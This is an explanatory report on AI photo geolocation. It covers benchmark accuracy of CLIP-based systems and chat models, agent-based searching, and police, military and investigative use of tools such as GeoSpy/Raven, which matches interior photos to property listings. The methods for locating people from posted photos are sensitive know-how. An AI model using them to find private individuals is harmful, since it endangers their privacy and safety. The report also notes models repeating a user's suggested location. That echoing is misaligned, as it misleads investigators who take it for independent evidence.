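4. Repeat this with random neurons that are equally active and have equally large weights.
5. Check accuracy on ordinary objects, to make sure that the change has not simply damaged the model.

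For country c, the result to look at is the loss on its own photos minus the loss on everyone else's:

effect = (A − A′) − (B − B′)

Here A is accuracy on photos from country c, B is accuracy on photos from other countries, and A′ and B′ are those accuracies after silencing the neuron. Suppose silencing the Australia neuron lowered accuracy on Australian photos from 60% to 45%, and on all others from 35% to 34%. The effect would be 15 − 1 = 14 points. If silencing random neurons gave an effect of about 1 point, the model would be using the Australia neuron to locate Australian photos.

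The test needs enough photos per country. Country211 has 100, which gives a standard error of about 5 points on an accuracy of 60%. OpenStreetView-5M averages about 930 test photos per country or territory, which reduces the error to 1.6 points, though small territories have fewer photos.

Retraining a linear probe after silencing the region neurons would test whether other units hold the same information. If accuracy recovered, other units held that information, although the original model used the region neurons. If it did not, the region neurons held information that a linear classifier could not find elsewhere. Keeping only the region neurons and replacing the other units' activations with their averages would show how accurately images can be located from the region neurons alone.

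Even a large effect in RN50x4 would not establish the same effect in PIGEON. Researchers would have to repeat the test on PIGEON's own encoder, before and after its geographic training, silencing whole heads or directions as well as single neurons. They would also have to measure the effects that pass through later layers, because other units in a transformer can compensate for a silenced one. Haas and colleagues chose not to release PIGEON's weights, so outsiders would have to train a copy first. StreetCLIP is easier to test because its weights are public.

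## How accurate are today's systems, and where do they fail?

On IM2GPS3k, a widely used test of ordinary photos, the best systems published in 2026 place between a fifth and a quarter of the photos within 1 km of where they were taken, and about four fifths within 750 km. Most of these specialized geolocation systems use CLIP or a similar encoder. General vision-language models, which anyone can ask about a photo, do better than several of them when the test excludes other pictures by the same photographers.

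### Why street and country rankings differ

The Pinpoint figures below come from Chuzhoy and colleagues, and the others from *GeoSearch*.

| System | Main parts | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoSearch | CLIP, photo database, web search, chat model | 23.6% | 55.1% | 79.8% |
| Pinpoint | SigLIP2, photo database, reranker | 20.5% | 47.4% | 79.0% |
| GeoRanker | CLIP, photo database, chat model | 18.8% | 45.1% | 76.3% |
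| Geo-R | Chat model | 18.1% | 41.5% | 75.3% |
| GeoCLIP | Frozen CLIP, gallery of coordinates | 14.1% | 34.5% | 69.7% |
| PIGEOTTO | Adapted CLIP, geocells | 11.3% | 36.7% | 72.4% |
| GLOBE | Chat model trained for geolocation | 9.8% | 40.2% | 71.5% |
| GeoBayes | Chat model | 6.3% | 34.7% | 73.7% |

The top four systems rank in the same order at all three radii. Of the rest, GeoCLIP is the best at 1 km and the worst at 750 km, and the reverse is true of GeoBayes.

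To place a photo within 750 km of where it was taken, a system has to recognise features shared across a wide area, such as plants, road markings and language, but to place it within 1 km, it has to recognise the spot itself, which is much easier with a reference photo from close by. GeoSearch reports that replacing GeoRanker's Flickr database with street-view images lowered the system's accuracy from 18.8% to 10.1% at 1 km, but only from 76.3% to 72.9% at 750 km.

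Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. GLOBE names a city and a country, and a mapping service converts the name into one point for the whole city. If a photo was taken 6 km from that point, the right city name counts as correct at 25 km but wrong at 1 km. GeoSearch's chat model describes the place in words, and the description is then converted in a similar way. When the model gave coordinates directly instead, accuracy fell from 23.6% to 20.8% at 1 km but rose from 79.8% to 81.1% at 750 km.

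Small differences between the scores in the table mean little. Jiang and colleagues found that only 198 people took the 2,997 photos in IM2GPS3k, and that ten of them took a third of the photos. A system can therefore gain several points by doing well on photos from a few people's travels.

The systems also differ greatly in speed. GeoSearch needs about 6 seconds per photo, Pinpoint 0.1 seconds and GeoCLIP 0.008 seconds. At those rates, a million photos would take GeoSearch about 69 days, Pinpoint about 28 hours and GeoCLIP a little over 2 hours. The comparison is rough because the teams measured under different conditions, but someone searching a large collection may well prefer a faster system even if it is less accurate.

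### Chat models against specialised systems

In October and November 2026, Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol for the coordinates of photos, without giving the models any reference photos. They ran the specialised systems twice, first with the usual reference photos and then with those by photographers in the test set removed. The country results in the table are for 5,000 street-level images from OpenStreetView-5M, and the 1 km results are for the 4,536 photos in YFCC4k. The PLONK system generates locations.

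| System | Right country, usual data | Right country, photographers removed | Within 1 km, usual data | Within 1 km, photographers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | 66.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | 57.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| GeoRanker | 70.8% | 47.8% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| PLONK | 73.6% | 46.9% | – | – |
| Copying the most similar photo | 70.7% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 8.3% |

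Specialised systems come first on both tests with the usual data, but both chat models overtake them when the data excludes other pictures by the photographers who took the test images. PLONK goes from 7 points ahead of Gemini to 19.5 points behind (95% interval 16 to 23), so chance cannot explain the reversal.

The chat models are not the most accurate at every radius. On YFCC4k, GPT-6.1 Sol placed 56.3% of photos within 750 km, compared with 59.6% for GeoRanker even after the removal and 55.0% for GeoCLIP. The two older systems had some advantage on this test because their developers trained them on Flickr collections that still included photos by the test photographers.

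The chat models may also have had help, because the GPS coordinates are visible as text in 274 of the 5,000 street-level images. Gemini placed 348 images within 1 km. If it read the coordinates in all 274, it placed only 74 of the other 4,726 (1.6%) that accurately. The country ranking would stay the same, because reading the coordinates could add at most 5.5 points, and after the removal Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol led GeoRanker by 18.6 and 10.1 points.

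The models' training data could also have included the Flickr photos. Jiang and colleagues checked how often a guess fell within 10 metres of the true location, as it would if a model had memorised the coordinates. This happened for 0.55% of Gemini's guesses, compared with 14.35% for a retrieval system whose database contained some of the test photos. The models had evidently not memorised the coordinates, but the check would not detect a model that had memorised a caption naming the neighbourhood.

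These are the newest models in the studies discussed here, but OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones, so chat models could probably do better than these scores by December 2026.

It is unclear whether any of this ability in the closed chat models comes from a CLIP-like encoder. The open model LLaVA has a CLIP image encoder, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable details about their current models, so those models' scores are not evidence for or against CLIP's features, let alone its region neurons. Pinpoint's result is more informative because it uses a frozen encoder trained on captions and no chat model, yet comes within a point of GeoSearch at 750 km.

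### How an agent works through a photo

A chat model can use outside tools to check its first guess and narrow it down, as in the system Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built in *LocationAgent*. A "reasoner" decides what to check next, an "executor" runs the check, and a "recorder" keeps track of the evidence so that the system does not repeat searches or invent results. The tools can crop the image, read text, look up regional architecture, and search the web by text or image.

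The team describes the narrowing with a formula:

Lₜ₊₁ = { l in Lₜ : l is consistent with eₜ₊₁ }

Here Lₜ is the set of places still possible after step t, and eₜ₊₁ is the next piece of evidence. Some evidence rules out far more places than other evidence. A McDonald's sign suggests only a fairly commercial area, while a sign for Bainian Yili points to Beijing and its surroundings. Taken literally, the formula can never restore a place that a misleading clue has removed. The recorder is supposed to help by letting the reasoner look back and revise.

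In the paper's worked example, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the visible text and identifies structures at the same time, and finds a bridge in the style of Jiangnan, the region around the lower Yangtze.
2. It checks which places with such bridges also fit the industrial buildings in the photo.
3. It retrieves a list of specific sites that might match.
4. It works out which administrative area they belong to and settles on Shanghai.

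The team tested the system on 300 photos from China. They came from Tuxun, a website where users post pictures for others to locate.

| System | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocationAgent | 52.3% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Without text search | 36.3% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Without image search | 21.3% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision, the underlying chat model, alone | 2.0% | 47.7% | 64.3% |
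| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 40.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.7% | 39.3% | 53.7% |
| GeoCLIP | 7.0% | 16.3% | 28.3% |

Tools make a large difference, and image search matters most. But as with GeoSearch, the test photos were already online, so an image search could return the same picture with its location. The annotators also kept only photos they could locate themselves.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that the agent's coordinates fell in the right city for every photo, and that the city the agent named always matched its coordinates. The named city should then also have been right every time, but the reported figure is 84.7%. The results support the claim that searching helps, but the exact scores need checking.

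### Tests in Street View

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 chat models in a version of Street View where they could turn, zoom and walk. In 122 of the 282 tasks, the model had to give the coordinates of its starting point, and 42 of those tasks were rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships.

The best model on those rounds, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The finalists had only one minute per round, but they could place their guess on a map. Taking the better of two guesses also makes the human score higher than one expert would achieve.

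Many low scores had little to do with geography. Across all models, 46% of championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model used up its 40 steps without answering or answered that it did not know. Claude Fable 5 came eleventh, but it ran out of steps in 15 of its 42 rounds. If all 15 scored zero, it averaged about 4,390 points on the other 27, slightly more than Opus 4.8's overall average. The rounds it finished may have been easier.

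Most models scored higher when they could not walk. Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 points without moving, after looking at less than a third of the surrounding scene in a typical round. One panorama is evidently enough for the strongest models to find the right part of a country, and walking mostly uses up steps.

In another group of tasks, models had to name a street, city, state or country. The five best models on these tasks named the right country in 22 to 24 of 27 cases, but the right street in only 3 to 5 of 11. Models were also less accurate at finer scales on IM2GPS3k, although 11 street questions are too few for a precise estimate.

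Web search had mixed effects. It nearly doubled Kimi K2.5's score on the championship rounds, from 2,016 to 3,999, mainly because the model no longer declined to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 1,698 to zero because it spent its steps searching. Mao and colleagues gave the models a text search and a tool for reading web pages, but not image search, the tool that had helped LocationAgent most.

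In another navigation test, *GeoAgent* (2026) reports a median error of 5 km for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 688 km for Claude Haiku 4.5. The human reference was 996 km, so whether a model "beats humans" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Gemini had the best median, but GPT-5 Mini had a smaller mean error and named the right country more often. Gemini was apparently more precise when it was right, but its big mistakes were more frequent or larger.

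### Which photos and places are hard

Photos from densely populated places are easier to locate. Haas and colleagues divided PIGEON's 5,000 test locations into five equal groups by population density. The median error was below 10 km in the densest group, compared with 44 km overall, and it was larger where fewer people live. Cities have more signs and distinctive buildings, and they also tend to have smaller geocells and more training locations nearby. Haas and colleagues did not separate these causes.

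Most people live in the denser areas, so an average over places can understate how well a system locates where people spend their time. PIGEON's training images included many rural roads, while PIGEOTTO's were mostly urban, so the accuracy gap between city and countryside may be wider for PIGEOTTO, though Haas and colleagues did not measure it.

PIGEON was most uncertain about photos of tunnels, water, forests, dark scenes, interiors and football stadiums. PIGEOTTO failed on photos of a buoy in the sea, a water bottle and several night scenes, and it confused wine regions in Australia and New Zealand. However, it placed a close-up of leaves within 671 km of its true location.

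PIGEOTTO placed a photo of someone drinking from a red cup within 13 km of its true location, though the photo has few clues. The photo comes from YFCC26k, and Jiang and colleagues found that 70% of the photos in that set are by people who also have pictures in the standard Flickr training collection, which PIGEOTTO used. The system may have recognised the photographer's camera or another photo from the same occasion.

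*GeoSearch* reports similar failures, with errors of more than 2,500 km. The misplaced pictures include natural scenery, food, vehicles, and ordinary people with little background. Web search does not help when no matching picture exists, and it can mislead when similar buildings stand in several places.

Accuracy also seems to vary between parts of the world. GeoCLIP places 34.5% of IM2GPS3k photos within 25 km, but only 16.3% of LocationAgent's Chinese photos. For GLOBE the figures are 40.2% and 21.0%. Li, Xiao and colleagues suggest that small chat models such as GLOBE do well on the older tests because those tests overlap with their training data. The gap could also come from a shortage of training photos from China, or from the different kinds of pictures in the two sets.

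The standard tests are poorly suited to comparing rich and poor countries. As Chuzhoy and colleagues note, Flickr favours English-speaking and densely populated regions. Street View is absent or scarce in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. Tests based on either source therefore contain few photos from places where reference images are also scarce, which probably inflates average accuracy. A fair comparison would use similar photos from each country and report each photo's distance from the nearest reference photo.

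### Does confidence track accuracy?

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the guesses to which it gives a 70% chance of lying within 25 km, about 70% should do so. Haas and colleagues looked at uncertainty in a different way, using the entropy of PIGEON's probabilities for its geocells:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one cell has all the probability, 0.69 when two cells share it equally, and 7.7 when all 2,203 cells are equally likely. The hard scenes listed above had the highest values, so entropy can be used to find many of the photos that offer few clues. But it can't be used to find confident mistakes. For example, a photo of a good Eiffel Tower copy in China could produce low entropy and a guess in Paris. To test calibration, researchers would have to group the guesses by confidence and count how many in each group were right.

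GeoSearch is less accurate without its similarity threshold, which is indirect evidence that confidence is useful. But the threshold also causes errors. In some cases, the system found a reliable web match, rejected it because of low confidence, and fell back on a wrong answer.

Chat models can decline to answer, which is a crude way of expressing uncertainty. On the 80 locations that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, Grok 4.3 averaged 4,419 points when it answered, more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered every time. But Grok's average over all 80 was only 1,547, so it answered about 28 of them. The locations it skipped may have been the hard ones, or may have included many that it could have solved.

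Unanswered photos also distort comparisons between papers. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) assigns an invalid answer an error of 20,015 km, about half the Earth's circumference, so if 1% of answers are invalid, they add about 200 km to the mean. Jiang and colleagues leave invalid answers out of the mean and count them as misses in the accuracy figures.

Asking a model to confirm a suspected location is riskier than asking an open question, because the model may repeat the suggestion and an investigator may mistake that for independent evidence. *GeoContext* (2026) tested five models on photos accompanied by location information from the user. A Gemini Flash model just repeated the place the user supplied in 12% of trials, Claude Opus 5 in 19% and a small Qwen model in 42%. Claude Opus 5 gave an answer within 1 km in 52.6% of trials, which is not comparable with results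 from photos alone.

### What high accuracy means for one photo

*Not Where You Think* (2026) reports a median error of 9 km and a mean error of 521 km for a geolocation method using Gemini 3 Flash. About 26% of the guesses were within 1 km, while 5% were more than 2,500 km off. The same set of guesses could make the method seem precise or unreliable, depending on which figure is quoted.

A median error of 9 km is not a margin of error for each guess, since about half of guesses miss by more than that. The system may place a photo of a shop front at the right address and a photo of a sofa on the wrong continent. In either case, the user sees only a point on a map and can't tell how large the error is.

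Even a correct guess at "street" level seldom identifies a home. A circle with a 1 km radius covers 3.1 km², which contains about 31,000 people in a city with 10,000 people per km². A 25 km radius covers nearly 2,000 km², more than Greater London. But someone who already knows a person's name, workplace or school may need only the right neighbourhood to find them.

People also rarely post just one photo. If each picture had an independent 26% chance of being located to within 1 km, the chance that at least one of ten would be is

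1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

Photos from one person are not independent, and the formula does not show which guess is right. But several guesses in the same neighbourhood would be stronger evidence than any one of them. The usual benchmarks score each photo separately, so they do not measure this.

The most relevant benchmark figure therefore depends on what else the person has put online. GeoRanker places 33% of YFCC4k photos within 1 km in the usual tests, where the database includes other pictures by the same photographers. That figure is relevant to someone with many public photos tagged with locations, since a searcher may have those photos in the database. Without the photographers' other pictures, GeoRanker places 12% within 1 km, which is the better guide for someone who has no such photos online.

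## Who uses photo geolocation to find people?

The best-documented commercial tool for locating photos is GeoSpy, now called Raven, which Graylark Technologies of Boston sells to police. Investigators of sex trafficking, journalists, intelligence agencies and the military also use or fund such tools. Most public information about GeoSpy comes from 404 Media, a technology news site that obtained police emails, tried the tool and checked some of the company's demonstrations.

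### From a public website to a police tool

GeoSpy launched on Christmas Eve 2023, according to the website Glitchwire, and anyone could use it for months. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, published in January 2025, describes people who made admiring videos about the tool and others who asked for help stalking specific women. The founder, Daniel Heinen, pushed back against such requests, and Graylark closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. According to the article, stalkers were in some cases already using the technology, but it is unknown how many of them found the person they were looking for.

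Police had shown interest in GeoSpy before the public lost access to it. *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025) quotes emails that 404 Media obtained from the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) through a public records request. In October 2024 an official in the Robbery-Homicide division asked for a single licence, but wrote that any purchase was about a year away. Heinen quoted $5,000 a year per user for 350 searches, or about $14 a search.

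By early 2026 the department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida had both bought access. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* cites internal police emails and describes these as the first confirmed purchases by law enforcement agencies. In one email, the sheriff's office wrote that its Cyber Crimes Bureau was piloting the tool and that early tests showed promise for developing leads. Glitchwire reports that officials at the sheriff's office also cautioned that any result must be corroborated by ordinary investigative methods. According to Bot Mutiny's *Raven (GeoSpy) Pitches Police on Interior Photo Geolocation* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's later reporting, the office also had a custom model trained for Miami-Dade County.

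The emails are good evidence of purchases and plans, but they contain little about results. The sheriff's office later told 404 Media that its use of the tool had been "limited and largely exploratory". It said staff had tried the tool in a few cases and that it had led to no significant breakthroughs or arrests.

In 2025, Graylark claimed that an unnamed metropolitan police department had used GeoSpy to find a fugitive from a photo of his car on Instagram. The company says police found the location within 20 minutes and made an arrest, although the area was a new development with almost no public map data. Outsiders can't check the story without the department's name. The lack of map data also makes it harder to understand what the tool could have compared the photo with. Officers may already have known roughly where the man was.

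Graylark now restricts the tool to government agencies and "enterprise" users, but it is unclear which companies that includes. In 2025 someone on Graylark's Discord chat server asked for access on behalf of a private intelligence firm. Cox could not get a comment from the firm.

### Matching a room to a property

Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reported in October 2026 that Raven could identify the home in which someone took an indoor photo. Heinen had already posted a video in July 2025 in which the tool returned an address from a TikTok picture of an interior wall. In October 2026, Heinen announced broader coverage, writing that Raven could now search "millions of short-term rental units worldwide" and that the company was investing in hotels, houses and apartments in the United States.

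404 Media compared the results of three of the company's demonstrations with public property listings, as Bot Mutiny relates:

| Photo in the demonstration | Raven's answer | What 404 Media found |
|---|---|---|
| A washer and dryer | A property in Charlotte, North Carolina | The text quotes an Airbnb listing whose photos show the same property |
| A bathroom | A beach house in Montecito, California | The text quotes a listing on Vrbo, a holiday rental site |
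| Another interior | An address in San Francisco | Other pictures that Raven returned are identical to photos on Zillow, a property site |

These checks make it very likely that Raven compares photos with pictures from property listings. They are much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because Graylark chose the examples, and 404 Media noted that the videos may not show the tool's real speed or abilities. Cox's podcast notes from four days later, *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* (2026), described the feature more cautiously, as something Raven "now says it can" do. The headline of TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) goes further than the evidence, which shows that two agencies bought access to Raven but not that either has located a home from an interior photo.

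According to 404 Media, Raven picks out distinctive features of a room and finds other photos that probably show the same property, even from a different angle. Identifying a specific property this way requires another photo of it, and knowledge of regions helps little. A neuron that responds to Japan might help the system recognise a Japanese kitchen, but it can't distinguish one flat in Osaka from another.

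Heinen has said that Graylark did not train the original tool to locate interiors. He discovered the ability when he uploaded a bathroom selfie his girlfriend had taken and the tool correctly placed it in San Francisco. One correct city is weak evidence, but it suggests that the tool estimated a general area from broad visual features, which is a different task from finding an address in a collection of listings.

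The size of that collection affects how far to trust a match. Let N be the number of properties searched, f the chance that a given wrong property looks like a match, and q the chance that the right property is in the collection and the tool finds it. An average search then returns q right matches and N × f wrong ones, so

share of matches that are right = q / (q + N × f)

Suppose a search has a 30% chance of matching a photo to the right rental (q = 0.3) and a one in two million chance of matching it to any given wrong one (f). These numbers are invented. A search of two million rentals would then return one wrong match on average, and only 23% of all matches would be right. If the investigator already knew the city and searched only its 20,000 rentals, 97% of matches would be right. But if the photo came from a home that was never listed, q would be zero and every match would be wrong.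 This could happen often, since TechSpot notes that Raven's abilities appear limited to certain properties.

An investigator can catch many of these errors by comparing the photo with pictures of the proposed property, which is an advantage over having only a pin on a map. This comparison works less well in apartment blocks and hotels where many rooms have the same fittings.

Accounts differ on how Graylark obtained the listing photos. 404 Media concluded that Raven pulls data from Zillow "in some form". Airbnb and Zillow said their terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of their pages. Airbnb also said it had no relationship with Graylark and was reviewing the case. In 2025 Heinen had said Graylark licensed geotagged data through partnerships and purchases. He did not name the sellers, so the photos could have reached Graylark through another company.

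### Does Raven use CLIP?

Nobody has shown that Graylark's geolocation tool uses CLIP. Glitchwire reports that Graylark's website describes a "vision transformer" that breaks an image into elements such as vegetation, soil, architecture and sky. One function estimates the region and returns a ranked list of matches, another narrows the search to a street, and a third identifies the make, model and year of vehicles. According to marketing material that Cox quotes, Graylark trained the tool on hundreds of millions of images. Neither account mentions CLIP.

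The term "vision transformer" is too general to settle the question, because it covers both PIGEON's CLIP encoder and DINOv2, whose developers trained it without captions. Narrowing a region down to a street resembles PIGEON's step from geocells to reference photos, but researchers used coarse and fine searches before CLIP existed.

The best-known CLIP-based geolocation systems, StreetCLIP, PIGEON and GeoCLIP, all date from 2023. GeoSpy launched at the end of that year for much the same purpose. Graylark may have used one of those earlier systems, trained a similar encoder of its own, or built something different. Establishing a link would require a statement from the company or access to the model. Even if Raven were confirmed to use a CLIP encoder, it would still be unclear whether region neurons contribute to its answers.

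### Investigators of trafficking and child abuse

Heinen presents the interior search as a way to help investigators of trafficking and exploitation, who often have a photo of a victim in an unknown room. Researchers worked on this problem for years before Raven. *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (2024) explains that traffickers frequently photograph victims in hotel rooms for advertisements. If investigators can identify the hotel, they may find current victims there or learn where past victims stayed.

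The review describes Hotels-50K, a collection of about a million training images from 50,000 hotels. Most come from travel websites, but 55,061 (about 5%) come from TraffickCam, an app travellers use to upload pictures of their hotel rooms. The 13,900 hotels with TraffickCam photos have an average of four each. These photos are valuable because they look more like the ones in trafficking cases than travel-site pictures do. The test set consists entirely of TraffickCam photos, so a system can't score well just by matching one professional photo with another.

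Abby Stylianou, the computer scientist who created TraffickCam, put tighter limits on it than GeoSpy had when it was open to the public. Global Sisters Report, a Catholic news outlet, writes that very few people have access, that staff monitor every query, and that almost all use goes through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that helps police find children. The system does not do face recognition. The journalist Jason Fields reports that investigators must erase the victim from the picture before uploading it, partly to keep the victim's image from circulating further.

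Some evidence suggests that the method helps. In TRAILS's *App Developed by a Saint Louis University Researcher Helps Stop Human Trafficking*, Stylianou says NCMEC told her team it had used the system successfully in trafficking cases. Earlier, an NCMEC director told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that a couple of advertisements had produced leads, and Fields wrote that it was unclear whether Hotels-50K had directly saved anyone. Neither account gives a number of cases or describes one that outsiders could examine. That is understandable where the victims are children, but the public has to rely on the organisation's word.

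### Journalists and open-source researchers

Journalists use geolocation to check whether a photo or video shows the place named in its caption. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works with publicly available material, has tested AI models for this work since June 2025. The third round of tests, reported in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), used 52 photos that had never appeared online, so the models could not find the same picture on the web. Several models placed at least ten of the photos within 1 km of the correct location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

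An investigator has to know which building a picture shows, but GeoGuessr scores barely increase with that kind of precision. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. They conclude that the strongest models can narrow down the area faster than a person under some conditions, but that people still have to confirm the location.

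The test included GeoCLIP, so investigative journalists have at least tried a system built on CLIP. The top three models were general chat models from Anthropic and Google, whose image encoders are not public. Bellingcat is also developing its own tools for AI agents, and preliminary tests suggest that these improve the results further.

### Intelligence agencies and the military

US intelligence agencies were paying for this kind of research long before GeoSpy. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for them, ran a programme called Finder to work out where photos and videos were taken. According to IARPA, existing systems worked best in populated or much-visited places with notable features such as mountains or buildings. IARPA's *Finder Proposers Day Brief* set the wider goal of locating any outdoor scene at ground level, in any region, season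 or weather. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, discussed Finder with defence reporters, and C4ISRNET's *The intel community wants to geotag photos* describes it as valuable for finding terrorists who post pictures online with location tagging switched off.

A newer programme, LocUS, adds indoor scenes and sound. IARPA's *LocUS DRAFT program overview* (2025) lists trafficking, hostage recovery and the search for "malign actors" on social media or confiscated devices among its uses. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the draft's target is a location within 250 metres at 90% confidence, without face or voice recognition. This is a research target, not a measure of what agencies can do today. The best published systems place about a quarter of ordinary photos within 1 km, a circle with 16 times the area.

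Some tools have moved beyond the planning stage. SRI, a research institute in California, worked with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency on HUNTER, a system meant to relieve analysts of comparing images by hand with terrain models and overhead pictures, which is slow and often fails. The defence contractor AV advertises a system called GeoPoint. It says GeoPoint locates pictures from phones, surveillance cameras and low-flying drones in three to five minutes each, using more than 250 million reference images, and flags photos it can't locate. These descriptions come from SRI and AV themselves, and neither mentions a test by an outside group.

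The US military has also paid for academic research, including work on GeoCLIP, a system based on CLIP. Haas and colleagues wrote in the PIGEON paper that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first leading geolocation paper in five years without military funding. They cited TransLocator, supported by the US Department of Defense, and GeoDecoder, supported by the US Army. The GeoCLIP paper, which came out a few months later, acknowledges a US Army contract. Two of its researchers, Vivanco Cepeda and Shah, had also worked on GeoDecoder.

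The Army's funding of GeoCLIP is the firmest documented connection between CLIP-based geolocation and the military, but it doesn't show that soldiers use the method. Armies fund much work that they never deploy. Anyone can also use the published method, including the journalists at Bellingcat.

General chat models may matter more for this kind of work than any specialised system. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) treats photo geolocation as part of "targeting", which means identifying a person and then locating them. In its test on 6,000 Flickr photos, the best model had a median error of 37 km. Anthropic called this close to superhuman, but compared it with the results of GeoGuessr players who had seen different pictures. The company also acknowledges that the tests do not represent a battlefield, where someone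 has to find a precise position in a thinly populated area almost in real time.

Anthropic argues more generally that much of the information needed to find someone is already online or for sale, so most people have been protected by the price of hiring an analyst to put it together. If a model does that work cheaply, it becomes worthwhile to search for people who never justified a week of an analyst's time. Photos are only one source of such information. In another of the company's tests, at least one of six models placed 135 of 1,697 Twitter users within 1 km of their apparent home, using a week of their posts and a web search. Anthropic judged 23 of these placements to be mostly lucky guesses.

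### Immigration enforcement

In August 2025 Heinen posted a video that opened with a message on X blaming a killing in Los Angeles on sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities. In the video, a user crops doorbell-camera footage to a house in the background, and GeoSpy returns an address. Cox notes that Los Angeles is a sanctuary city, where local police cannot legally help with immigration enforcement. The video suggests that Graylark saw immigration as a selling point, but it is not evidence that immigration officers use the tool.

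FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) covers the US Department of Homeland Security's list of more than 200 uses of AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had added 25 since the previous summer, including tools to review data from phones and confirm people's identities. The article mentions no tool for identifying where a photo was taken, though it describes only part of the list.

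The list does show how a geolocation tool might avoid closer scrutiny. Federal rules presume that many uses of AI in law enforcement are "high-impact" and require extra safeguards. The department exempted 46 such uses, in most cases because the tool supports decisions but is not the main basis for them. An agency could make the same argument about a photo's location, since police already describe it as a lead. But a lead that sends armed officers to a house can have serious consequences even if a person made the final decision. The rules apply to federal agencies, not to the LAPD or the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office.

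### The case for and against police use

Police have the strongest case for using photo geolocation when a photo is the only clue to where someone in danger is. Specialists can sometimes work out the location by hand, but the skill takes years to learn, and few police departments have anyone who can do it. A tool that suggests an address in seconds lets an ordinary detective start checking the same day. A wrong suggestion does little harm if the detective compares photographs, looks for other evidence and drops the suggestion.

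That argument depends on how accurate the tool is and how carefully officers check its results, and there is little public evidence on either. Graylark claims the tool is accurate to within one to five metres in cities where it has built a custom model. 404 Media tested the early version and was impressed. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also had access and told Cox that the tool was "not very accurate" in his experience. He warned that it could lead to false accusations and the harassment of innocent people. They may disagree because they used different photos or versions of the tool, since accuracy varies so much with the picture and the place. None of the three has published a test set with its account.

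This reporting includes no independently confirmed arrests based on GeoSpy and no documented wrongful ones. Neither absence means much, because GeoSpy has only two known police customers and one is still experimenting with it. Departments could supply better evidence by recording every search, whether the proposed location was correct, and what officers did next.

Police may also misuse such a tool. According to TechSpot, dozens of officers face accusations of using licence-plate cameras to stalk women. Limiting Raven to agencies and companies keeps out most of the public, but it doesn't stop someone inside a police department with a personal motive. TraffickCam monitors every query, which is a more direct safeguard. At 350 searches a year per user, a supervisor could realistically review each one.

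Quintin wants community oversight, transparency and accountability for misuse if the LAPD uses tools like GeoSpy. Heinen told the publication Indicator that it was not his job "to play the ethics game" and that elected officials would work out the rules. But officials can only work out the rules if they know which agencies have the tool. In Los Angeles and Miami-Dade, the public learned of the purchases because reporters requested the emails.

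In 2026 a US judge ruled that a warrantless search of data from Flock, a network of licence-plate cameras, was unconstitutional, but that ruling does not settle whether police need a warrant to geolocate a photo. Flock's cameras record cars whether or not anyone suspects the driver, while a Raven search starts from one picture that police already have, often one that its owner posted in public. A court could reasonably give weight to that difference, or to the fact that the search may reveal a private address the owner never disclosed.

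## What protects people who post photos?

Many phones save GPS coordinates in a photo's metadata. Deleting them removes a record of where the photo was taken that is usually accurate to within a few metres, and major platforms and operating systems have begun to do this by default. But geolocation systems can still estimate the location from the signs, plants, road markings and buildings in the picture.

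*Not Where You Think* used 525 outdoor photos without metadata, excluding famous landmarks and pictures that gave their location away directly. Gemini 3 Flash still placed about a quarter of them within 1 km. The whole run cost $95, or about 18 cents per photo. Deleting metadata therefore removes a free and nearly certain way to locate a photo, but someone can still get an uncertain estimate cheaply.

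### Withholding the model

Haas and colleagues published PIGEON's code so that other academics could check their work, but withheld the weights to limit misuse. They wrote that no system could yet find the right street reliably, and that the risk would grow as precision improved. Three of the four researchers had released StreetCLIP's weights earlier the same year. Its model card advises against locating private photos, but nothing in the downloaded file enforces that. The geolocal page for StreetCLIP shows about 17,000 downloads in one month, but not what people used the model for.

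A skilled team could build a model like PIGEON even though its weights are withheld. The paper and code explain each step, PIGEOTTO's training pictures came from Flickr and Wikipedia, and StreetCLIP's training needed only three or four graphics processors. Withholding the weights stops people who can't train a model, probably including most stalkers, but only as long as nothing comparable is easy to use.

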